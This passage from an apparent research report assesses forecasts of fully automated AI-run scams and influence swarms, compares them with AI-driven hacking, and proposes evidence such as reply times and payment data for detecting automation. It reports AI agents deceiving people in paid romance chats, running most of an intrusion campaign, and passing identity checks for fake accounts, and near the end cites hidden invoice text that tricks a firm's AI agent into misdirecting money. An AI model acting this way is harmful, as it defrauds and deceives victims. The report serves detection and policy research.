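The cost might also be too small to deter anyone. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, the 1.33 million tokens would cost 13 cents. A scammer could avoid most of this cost by limiting the length of each conversation or telling the agent to ignore unrelated requests. Xing and colleagues ran these tests on one small model and did not show that TokenTrap makes scams less successful.

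Baiting agents that look for payment accounts may do scammers more damage. In the simulation by Satyam and colleagues, scamming became unprofitable only when baiting agents made up 55% to 60% of contacts, which would require more fake victims than real ones. But even at 10%, the baiting agents obtained payment details 39 times per 1,000 contacts. If the scammer lost a $100 account each time, that would add an average of $3.90 to the cost of each contact, nearly twice the cost of the closer in the delivery-fee case.

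## Forecasts of when full automation arrives

Companies that sell fraud defences expect AI agents to run scams without people very soon, and one expects it this year. Researchers who interviewed scam workers expect people to keep collecting the victims' money. The two groups disagree partly because they are predicting different events. The first fully automated scam might come years before such scams are cheap, and even longer before they are common.

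### Three thresholds

The verified-case threshold is met when outsiders confirm a single fraud operation that AI agents ran end to end. A fair test would require seized records or an AI company's logs showing that at least 100 victims paid within a month, and that no person handled any individual victim at any stage from targeting to cash-out. The 100-victim minimum is arbitrary, but it rules out a demonstration on a few people. The dating-app network fails this test because gig workers dealt with some of its users.

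Agents cross the cost threshold when they run a common type of scam more cheaply than workers do. The comparison should use the cost of each dollar the group keeps, because an agent can cost less to run but also bring in much less money. Suppose a staffed team spends $20 to bring in $100, and an agent spends a tenth as much but brings in a twentieth. The agent spends $2 to bring in $5, which is 40 cents per dollar, compared with the team's 20 cents. The accounts of a group that used both methods in the same months would show which one costs less per dollar kept.

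A type of scam reaches the majority threshold when operations run end to end by AI agents cause more than half of its reported losses in a year. Investigators could estimate this share by drawing cases at random, with every dollar lost equally likely to be selected, and checking whether AI agents ran each operation end to end. With 400 cases, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, provided the records were good enough to show this.

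Scams could cross the majority threshold even if agents never become cheaper than trafficked labour is today. Gressel and colleagues expect raids on scam compounds to make forced labour less viable, and a boss who can't keep trafficked workers has to compare agents with the remaining staff.

### What forecasters expect for scams

Experian, a credit-reporting company that also sells fraud detection, sets the nearest deadline. Its *2026 future of fraud forecast infographic* predicts that bots will carry out romance scams and relative-in-need scams "without a human behind the keyboard". Elsewhere, Experian (2026) predicts only that bots will "accelerate the scale" of such scams, which could come true if workers simply had better drafting tools. The infographic's wording comes close to predicting a verified case of full automation.

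BCG's forecast is mainly about what models will be able to do. Its consultants wrote in June 2026 that agents' capabilities had improved tenfold a year since 2024, and that if this continued, models could run scams lasting days or weeks within one to two years, or by mid-2027 to mid-2028. BCG assumes that open models take six to 12 months to catch up. On that timeline, criminals would first have a model this capable whose safeguards they could remove sometime between the end of 2027 and mid-2029. BCG's own summary, "within the next couple years", falls towards the early end of that range.

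Duration may be the wrong thing to extrapolate, though, because a romance scam is a long series of short replies. In the WhatsApp trial, older models kept up a relationship for a week by working from daily summaries, so none of them had to run continuously. Models may already be good enough at the replies, but nobody has shown that they can manage the payments and laundering.

The boldest forecast comes from the identity-check company Incode, which says agents could account for 90% of all fraud by 2028 (Mitchell, 2026, *Autonomous AI agents could drive 90% of fraud by 2028*). Incode bases this partly on the catalogue described earlier, in which nine in ten incidents were of a type that an agent could run. Inferring 90% of actual fraud from that figure assumes that criminals will automate almost everything they can within about two years.

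Mitchell reports that Incode also counted over five times as many American cases of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 as in 2023. Fivefold growth in two years is about 2.2-fold a year. In 2025, 2.2% of FBI complaints mentioned AI. If that share grew at the same rate, it would reach about 25% in 2028. Victims miss much of the AI that scammers use, so the true share in 2025 may have been higher. But it would have to have been about 8% to reach 90% by 2028, and agents would have to be running all of those frauds.

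Incode also argues that global scam losses are rising by nearly 20% a year while the workforce is limited to something like the 300,000 trafficked people in a United Nations estimate, so machines must explain the difference. A single estimate can't show that the workforce has stopped growing, and this one leaves out people who take the jobs voluntarily. Losses can also rise without more scammers. *Consumers lost $12.5 billion to fraud last year* (Gerut, 2026) cites US Federal Trade Commission figures in which losses rose by 25% while the number of reports held steady at 2.3 million.

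Incode's claim that AI phishing messages convert 4.5 times better than human ones may rest on a misreading of the 2024 spear-phishing trial. The trial found that ratio between the automated emails and the control group's emails, and human experts did as well as the AI.

Hilt and McArdle, of the security company Trend Micro, describe three phases but don't date them. AI first speeds up existing crime, then criminals trade specialised agents, and finally criminal enterprises run independently of the people who created them. The last phase goes further than an end-to-end operation, whose owners still set the goal and collect the money. They write that most criminals are still experimenting, but that adoption will be rapid once a leading group shows that agents are profitable, as it was when cryptocurrency transformed ransomware. On this view, scams would cross the majority threshold soon after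 the cost threshold.

Gressel and colleagues expect syndicates to copy any rival that increases its margins through automation. In the year before they wrote, they saw more automation of first contact and early trust-building. But they think people will probably still run the extraction stage. If so, romance-baiting would never produce a verified end-to-end case, even if very few workers remained.

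The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, is more cautious than the companies. In passages quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026), the experts say that the use of AI in scams and other crime is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence remain limited. They say AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. BCG's dates depend on progress continuing at its recent pace.

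### The argument about AI swarms

The best-known warning about influence operations is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025). *Science* published it in January 2026, according to UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026). The paper defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt in real time. The agents can also work across platforms with minimal human oversight.

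During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this shows the limits of human staff, who cost money and change tactics slowly. An AI swarm could test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked, while varying its accounts enough to escape detectors that look for similar behaviour. It could also enter existing communities and make a fringe view look like the majority's, which matters because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think.

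The main question is whether a shortage of labour was what held such operations back. Many of the operations in the AI companies' cases had plenty of content but no audience, and adding accounts doesn't create one. Joining existing communities might solve that problem, but this is still a proposal. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus cites as an early sign documents describing GoLaxy, a system built around harvested data, profiles and AI personas. These documents are evidence of what the builders wanted, but not of how many people the system has influenced.

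Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional and give no date. In an October 2026 follow-up, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of people and AI agents to come first, because people supply accounts, local knowledge and established reputations. They focus on Africa, where models' weaker command of many languages may limit automated campaigns but also makes those campaigns harder for automated defences to detect.

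The follow-up describes four levels, from lowest to highest: AI-assisted writing, personas that people direct, agents that adapt a campaign with less supervision, and swarms that revise their own goals. The Malaysian platform, with its 1,000 managed accounts, best fits the second level. The Bangladeshi video operation shows that an operation can automate nearly all of its work without becoming more adaptive. It was not a swarm, because its program requested the same fixed batches however viewers responded.

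In *AI swarms and the myth of the online public square*, pixelraider objects that the argument assumes online discussion once reflected what people really believed. But Schroeder and colleagues explicitly describe a public sphere that manipulation had already damaged, and they need only the weaker assumption that people still treat online opinion as a sign of what others think. The eight-week chatbot experiment described earlier is a more serious challenge because covert persuasion hardly moved anyone, although the experiment tested one persuader rather than an apparent crowd.

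### Predictions that have come due

Before the 2024 elections, forecasters widely predicted a "deepfake deluge". They were right that AI would be used in politics but mostly wrong about how. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that campaigns used AI to fake events involving candidates less than researchers had expected. Campaigns also used it openly, for promotion, and to dominate the conversation.

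The American midterms of November 2026 were another test. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that US officials and researchers feared foreign states would use their AI tools to interfere in the vote, but that in mid-October it was unclear whether they were doing so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes one case that was much simpler than a swarm. A Russia-linked video, probably made with AI, falsely accused a Texas Senate candidate of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the falsehoods. A month after the vote, it is too soon to rule out an undetected swarm.

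Experian's forecast period ends in less than four weeks. The stronger wording of the forecast was partly right, because Claude held romantic conversations for money on the dating apps without a human operator. But in the romance scams that OpenAI described in 2026, human scammers still asked for the money, and none of the cases described earlier is a relative-in-need scam run by an agent. The softer wording is almost impossible to prove wrong, as is Experian's prediction, which Gerut reports, that 2026 would be a "tipping point" for AI-enabled fraud. Experian also expected more fake job applicants, which was a safer prediction because American authorities had issued several warnings about them the year before.

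### From the Telegram bot to the dating apps

One way to extrapolate is from two cases eight months apart. In August 2025, the Telegram bot's customers sent the messages themselves, and in April 2026, the dating apps' personas sent their own. Another advance of the same size in the following eight months would have an agent persuading victims to make large transfers by December 2026. None of the cases described earlier shows an agent doing that.

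Anthropic calls the apps a "cousin" of the bot and says they operate at a much larger scale, but its user figures aren't comparable because they count customers for the bot but targets for the apps. If each of the bot's 10,000 customers had used it on five targets, it would have reached 50,000 people, twice as many as the apps.

The apps also avoided the hardest step, persuading someone to make a bank transfer. The line joins two different businesses, so extending it can't predict when extraction will be automated. The apps are good evidence only that models could sustain paid, deceptive conversations at scale by April 2026.

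### The comparison with computer intrusion

Automation has gone further in computer intrusion. Anthropic described one largely autonomous spying campaign in November 2025, and by September 2026 it had found every class of attacker it had investigated operating the same way. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another attacker targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days by repeating one successful method with small changes.

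People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned the stolen data into money. Anthropic also treats autonomy and harm as separate, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. If scams follow the same pattern, they will be semi-automated, with people still handling extraction and cash-out, much as Gressel and colleagues expect.

The comparison is weaker for small scams because each one involves much less money. The actor who attacked the AI companies had earlier sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. If a negotiator cost $5,000 (an invented figure), raising the chance of a $1.5 million payment by a third of a percentage point would cover that cost. Under the profit rule set out earlier, hackers would keep human negotiators even if an agent were nearly as good, while a group collecting $70 delivery fees might not.

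Agents can also practise on software more easily than on people. One Chinese-speaking group had agents test attacks on laboratory copies of security products and revise the code until it worked. A scammer has no copy of the victim to test on, may wait weeks to learn whether an approach has worked, and can rarely start again with the same person. Agents would learn faster from short scams with many victims.

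Most hackers use AI less fully than the notable cases suggest. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. But their score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible harm, so it doesn't measure automation directly, and better detection may explain some of the rise. Only 54 of the accounts (6.5%) used AI to move between machines inside a network, and AI use remained concentrated in the early stages of attacks throughout the year. The International AI Safety Report's findings support the same conclusion, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*.

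The actor who attacked the AI companies also ran what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory". Its bots signed up to exchanges and marketplaces, got past identity checks and stored the verified accounts for later use. Scam groups still pay people to obtain and replace accounts, and might be able to automate this work in the same way.

Hacking by autonomous AI agents went from one documented case to many in about ten months. If fake personas run by AI without human supervision spread equally fast after April 2026, several unrelated scam groups would be using them by February 2027. But hackers could download ready-made agent software, so the spread among scammers may take longer unless someone supplies them with similar software.

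### Which disagreements are real

The table places the scam forecasts on the three thresholds.

| Forecaster | Verified case | Cheaper than workers | Most losses in a scam type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experian (sells defences) | 2026, on its stronger wording | No forecast | No forecast |
| BCG (advises banks) | Models capable by 2027 or 2028 | Costs fall by 90% or more after that | No forecast |
| Incode (sells defences) | Already happening | Implied already | By 2028, for all fraud |
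| Hilt and McArdle (Trend Micro sells defences) | No date | No date | Soon after agents prove profitable |
| Gressel and colleagues (academic study) | Unlikely while people keep extraction | As access to models gets cheaper, for conversation | Unlikely while people keep extraction |

Every forecast with a date comes from a company that sells fraud defences or advises banks. Predicting that full automation will arrive soon helps these companies sell their products or advice, though the dates could still be right.

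Gressel and colleagues seem to disagree with Incode even about the present. Incode says that chatbots and agents running scams from first contact to payment are the fastest-growing method in its catalogue, while Gressel and colleagues' insider accounts included no such case. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement. Incode counts incidents rather than operations, and on the dating apps, a single user's experience could be automated from start to finish while the operation still employed people. Experian and BCG contradict each other more directly if Experian's stronger wording covers the whole scam, because BCG wrote in mid-2026 that models couldn't yet run a whole scam.

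BCG and Incode differ greatly on how much fraud agents will add. If the amount of fraud run by people stays constant and the total grows k-fold, the agents' share is

(k − 1) ÷ k.

If agents add to the fraud humans commit instead of replacing it, BCG's minimum forecast, a doubling of successful fraud, would mean agents commit half of the total, and Incode's figure of 90% would require a tenfold increase. Incode projects that US fraud losses could rise as much as 25-fold, which would put the agents' share at 96%. Reported US losses rose by 26% in 2025, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take about ten years.

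The companies and the interviewers also disagree about whether humans will keep asking victims for the money, and the answer may differ between large and small scams. Investment fraud made up about 41% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. If humans kept doing this step only in investment fraud, and its share of losses stayed the same, end-to-end AI operations could cause at most 59% of reported losses. But investment fraud was only about 7% of complaints, so Incode's 90% figure would still be possible as a share of cases.

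## Signs that would show full automation

Official figures rarely record whether a person or an AI agent ran a scam, so the forecasts will be hard to check against them. Eight less direct signs could show sooner whether agents are crossing any of the three thresholds. The levels in the table are judgements, set high enough that one group's experiment wouldn't reach most of them.

| Sign | Who holds the data | Level that would count as a signal | When it would appear |
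|---|---|---|---|
| AI personas per worker | AI companies, police with seized servers | Over 100 to 1 in two unrelated groups, with no worker on most paying victims | Middle |
| Stage of handover | Undercover researchers, AI companies | In three unrelated groups, agents get a second payment from people who have already paid once | Middle |
| Live video | Telegram, researchers who track job adverts | Several groups hold live calls using AI personas with no actor behind them | Early |
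| Chat jobs and compound headcounts | Telegram, aid groups, the UN | Both halve in a year while scam losses hold steady | Late |
| Account prices and ready-made agents | Researchers who watch criminal markets | Several sellers offer an agent that collects payments, and charge a share of the takings | Early |
| Small losses | Banks, payment apps | Confirmed scam payments under $100 triple in a year at several banks | Late |
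| Languages, hours and reply times | Messaging companies | A network chats in ten or more languages and replies no more slowly when its chats double | Middle |
| Reach of automated influence operations | Social media companies | 100,000 real users a month for three months, without state media or paid promotion | Late |

### Inside the operation

The dating apps had about three AI personas for each real person in April 2026. A much higher ratio would be evidence of full automation only if it came with records of who dealt with each paying victim. An operator can add thousands of profiles that nobody talks to, and a group with 1,000 personas would still be semi-automated if one human closer took every payment.

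A person can take over from the bot as early as the first reply, as in the compound operation where bots sent only the greetings. In the scams that OpenAI described in 2026, people still asked victims for the money.

Researchers can look for a later handover to a person by posing as victims, but the conversations have to be long. For *Victim as a Service* (2025), Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues built a system that gave 37 invented people social media accounts and used AI to answer the scammers who contacted them. Over seven weeks in summer 2025, it talked with 568 scammer accounts. Cryptocurrency addresses and payment-app accounts typically came up only after 70 to 75 messages, while the average conversation lasted 44 messages. Even when a model writes the request for money, a worker may be pasting it in. A second payment is better evidence than the first, because by then the victim often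 has doubts that a stock message can't answer.

Live video still seems to need people. LLMBase describes job adverts that offer up to $7,000 a month for making 100 to 150 video calls a day, or one every five to seven minutes, on shifts from 10 pm to 10 am Cambodia time. The adverts allow filters if the picture looks realistic, so a person is paid to make the calls even when the face on screen is altered.

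Demand for these human models could stay high even if scammers automated everything else. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* describes an advert that rents out a human face and voice by the month to scammers who work alone. A scammer who hires only a face and voice may already use software for the chat. A fall in such adverts wouldn't necessarily mean that software had replaced the models, since Telegram might have deleted the channels or scammers might have stopped offering video calls.

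### Jobs, accounts and software for sale

Scam bosses were still advertising for workers in late 2026. Headcounts are a much less precise sign than job adverts. Fortune (2025) cites United Nations estimates of hundreds of thousands of workers from over 50 countries, which are so rough that tens of thousands of jobs could disappear without changing them. Raids also empty compounds, and compound counts miss small teams in rented hotels. A falling headcount would point to automation only if scam losses held steady.

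Account prices are easier to follow. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of the daily cost of verifying a fake account on more than 500 platforms. The throwaway phone numbers used for verification typically cost less than 30 US cents, according to The Jerusalem Post. Accounts that look more trustworthy cost far more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a shop selling Google Ads accounts for between £5 and €300, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that compounds paid $70 to $100 for the identities behind social media profiles.

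A shift to agents could raise these prices by adding buyers, or lower them by increasing the supply. In *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*, Muncaster (2026) reports a security company's warning that AI has made it much easier to run scam phone farms, which operate many phones at once. Politics also affects prices. The University of Cambridge found that the price of fake Telegram and WhatsApp accounts surges before national elections.

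The sale of complete scam agents would be a clearer sign. SCRM Champion, the closest product that C4ADS (2026) examined, has no known feature for deciding when to ask for money. The sign would be stronger if sellers took a share of the proceeds, because they would then earn nothing unless victims paid. Sellers who charge a monthly fee get paid even if the agent fails.

An advert alone is weak evidence of full automation, because criminals also cheat their customers. Anthropic found resellers who offered cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole the login details of anyone who signed up.

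### Payments and messages

If AI agents make it cheaper to talk to victims, small scams should become worth running. Anthropic makes a similar argument about hacking, saying that autonomy makes "previously marginal targets viable" and encourages attackers to work in higher volumes. The FBI's average loss can't show whether this is happening with scams, because a few large investment losses could hide thousands of small ones. To find out, banks would have to count scam payments by size. Even then, more small losses wouldn't necessarily mean more AI agents, because a fake parcel fee can bring in small sums with hardly any conversation.

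On its own, wider language coverage is weak evidence of full automation. Workers in scam compounds already use ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, so an operation that adds a language may just have workers with a better translation tool.

The times at which scammers send messages can also mislead. In the conversations that Spokoyny and colleagues recorded, scammers sent most messages between 2 pm and 6 pm and few in the early morning, as people with working hours would. But the invented victims also kept sleeping hours, which probably explains part of the pattern. An agent can also pretend to sleep, as the one in the WhatsApp trial did, and people in a scam compound can work in shifts to cover the whole day.

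Steady reply times during a surge in conversations would be harder to explain away. If the number of conversations doubles within a day, a fixed team of workers will answer more slowly, but a group using agents can run more copies of the model. A messaging company could measure reply times without reading encrypted messages. It would first have to work out which accounts belong to the same operation, because a single persona may send no more messages than an ordinary user. It would also need some victims' chats to rule out simple scripts that send everyone the same quick answer.

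### Influence operations

None of the automated influence operations described so far has clearly reached the level in the table. Some of Anthropic's cases relied on state media, and two others depended on money. A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, which Anthropic linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates, had central funding and about 300 fake influencer accounts. An Iranian propaganda group paid to promote its content on more than 100 channels. Anthropic put these two cases in Category Three on the Breakout Scale.

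The three-month minimum is needed because a single post can spread through luck or a celebrity's share. Social media companies would also have to remove fake accounts from the audience count, since an operation can use them to inflate its readership. A change in a platform's recommendations could still bring real readers to an operation that had done nothing new, so the company should check whether similar accounts gained readers at the same time.

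### Early and late signs

Scam groups need working tools before they can dismiss their staff, so the earliest signs would be the sale of agents that can collect payments and live video personas that need no actor. Next, the AI would hand victims over to a human later in the conversation, or not at all. Job adverts and losses would change after that, and official statistics would change last. If a working agent went on sale in January 2027 and caused most of its losses in 2028, the FBI's annual figures wouldn't include those losses until 2029.

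Early signs will also produce more false alarms, since many products never work as advertised. An advert for a complete scam agent is a good reason to start undercover conversations with groups that buy the agent, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost money to the agent.

### How automation could go unseen

Switching to open-weight models would do the most to hide full automation. Spokoyny and colleagues first tried OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 3 to play their invented victims. The models often refused parts of the role or wrote unnaturally, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. Two newer open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, worked better. Running the conversations cost $72.61 in a month, so price would not stop a scam group from doing the same.

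The researchers rented these models from a hosting company, which could in principle have examined the messages. A group that runs a model on its own machines avoids that risk. But some groups may be more visible than they think, because Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek, which make open-weight models, had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude.

The wording of scam messages won't reveal much about automation either. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) used Reddit data to study mobile messaging scams and found that over 95% had similar content but different sentence structures. The researchers could not tell which messages a model had written.

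Four kinds of evidence would remain whichever model the scammers used:

- **Banks** would still see the payments, and can often learn where a scam began. Revolut, a finance app, traced 58% of the job scams reported to it in 2025 to Telegram, according to Bloomberg's *Revolut Warns of Telegram Fraud Surge With Job Scams Soaring* (2026).
- **Phone and messaging companies** would see new accounts, shared devices and the timing of messages.
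- **Seized servers** could show who or what sent each message. This is the strongest evidence, but police usually get it late and only from the groups they catch.
- **Undercover conversations** would show what a victim sees, including the request for money and the account meant to receive it.

Undercover conversations with scammers also reveal traces of human workers. One scammer sent Spokoyny and colleagues' system a request in Chinese to improve a sentence, apparently meant for a chatbot. Nigerian scammers used the word "alaye" to identify each other, and one complained that wasting time on the target cost money. Scammers would have much less reason to complain about this if an agent could do the chatting for two cents. If such traces became rare across hundreds of conversations, the use of agents would be a plausible explanation.

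Scammers replying to more of the messages they receive could be another sign of full automation. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes an AI system that wrote to scammers to get details of the accounts they used to receive money. Only about half of its first messages led to a conversation. An AI agent running the scam would have little reason to ignore the rest, although some may have gone to abandoned addresses.

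People still supervise most undercover systems. *Anansi* (2026), which chats with job scammers by text message, WhatsApp and Telegram, has a person step in when the model's replies might look artificial. Satyam and colleagues note that researchers have barely studied what happens when the scammer's replies are also automated. Two agents could keep each other talking indefinitely, so a long conversation would no longer show that the system was wasting a criminal's time.

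### A bank sees more small scam payments

Suppose that customers of one bank report 2,000 scam payments of $50 to $100 in one quarter and 6,000 in the same quarter a year later. All the numbers in this example are invented. The number of reports is

reports = N × s × r,

where N is the number of payments of this size to new recipients, s is the share that are scams, and r is the share of those scams that customers report. Tripling any one of these would triple the reports.

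| | Before | More scams | New payment app | Change in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to new recipients (N) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | 500,000 |
| Share that are scams (s) | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Share of scams reported (r) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Reports | 2,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The bank can read N from its own records. If a new app has made small payments more popular, N will have risen, mostly among customers who use the app. Scammers may also have moved to the app from other payment methods. In that case s would rise on the app, but scam payments by card and ordinary transfer would fall by a similar number.

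To find s, the bank could pick 1,000 of these payments at random from each quarter and ask the customers about them. It would expect about 20 scams in the first sample. A real tripling would produce about 60 in the second, a difference too large to be chance. If the second sample also contained about 20, and N hadn't changed, customers were reporting a larger share of the scams. New rules can increase reporting. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims tricked into making a transfer, which gives customers a stronger reason to report the scam.

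Even if the samples show that scams really have tripled, adding 20,000 victims in the quarter, people could still be doing the work. If each conversation takes a worker ten minutes and one in 25 ends in a payment, the extra victims required 500,000 conversations and about 83,000 hours. A worker on 12-hour shifts, six days a week, works 936 hours in a quarter, so about 90 workers could handle the extra conversations. Hiring 90 people would hardly show up in job adverts, so steady recruitment wouldn't prove that AI agents were doing the work.

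The victims' chats would help narrow down how the fraud was run. If most victims paid a fake parcel fee after a single text, the scammers needed neither AI agents nor a large staff. Some victims might have no chat because their own AI shopping agent paid the fraudster. RUSI gives a hypothetical example in which hidden text in an invoice tricks a small firm's AI agent into sending money to the wrong account.

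If the chats do contain real bargaining, the bank could pass the scammers' contact details to undercover researchers, who could write to the same group as several hundred invented customers at once. Slower replies would suggest a limited number of workers. If reply times stayed the same and the replies still fitted each customer, an agent would be more likely. The researchers would then need to continue up to the request for payment, and past it if they could safely send a small sum. If a person took over at that point, the bank would have found a real rise in scams and a largely automated operation, but not one that ran end to end.
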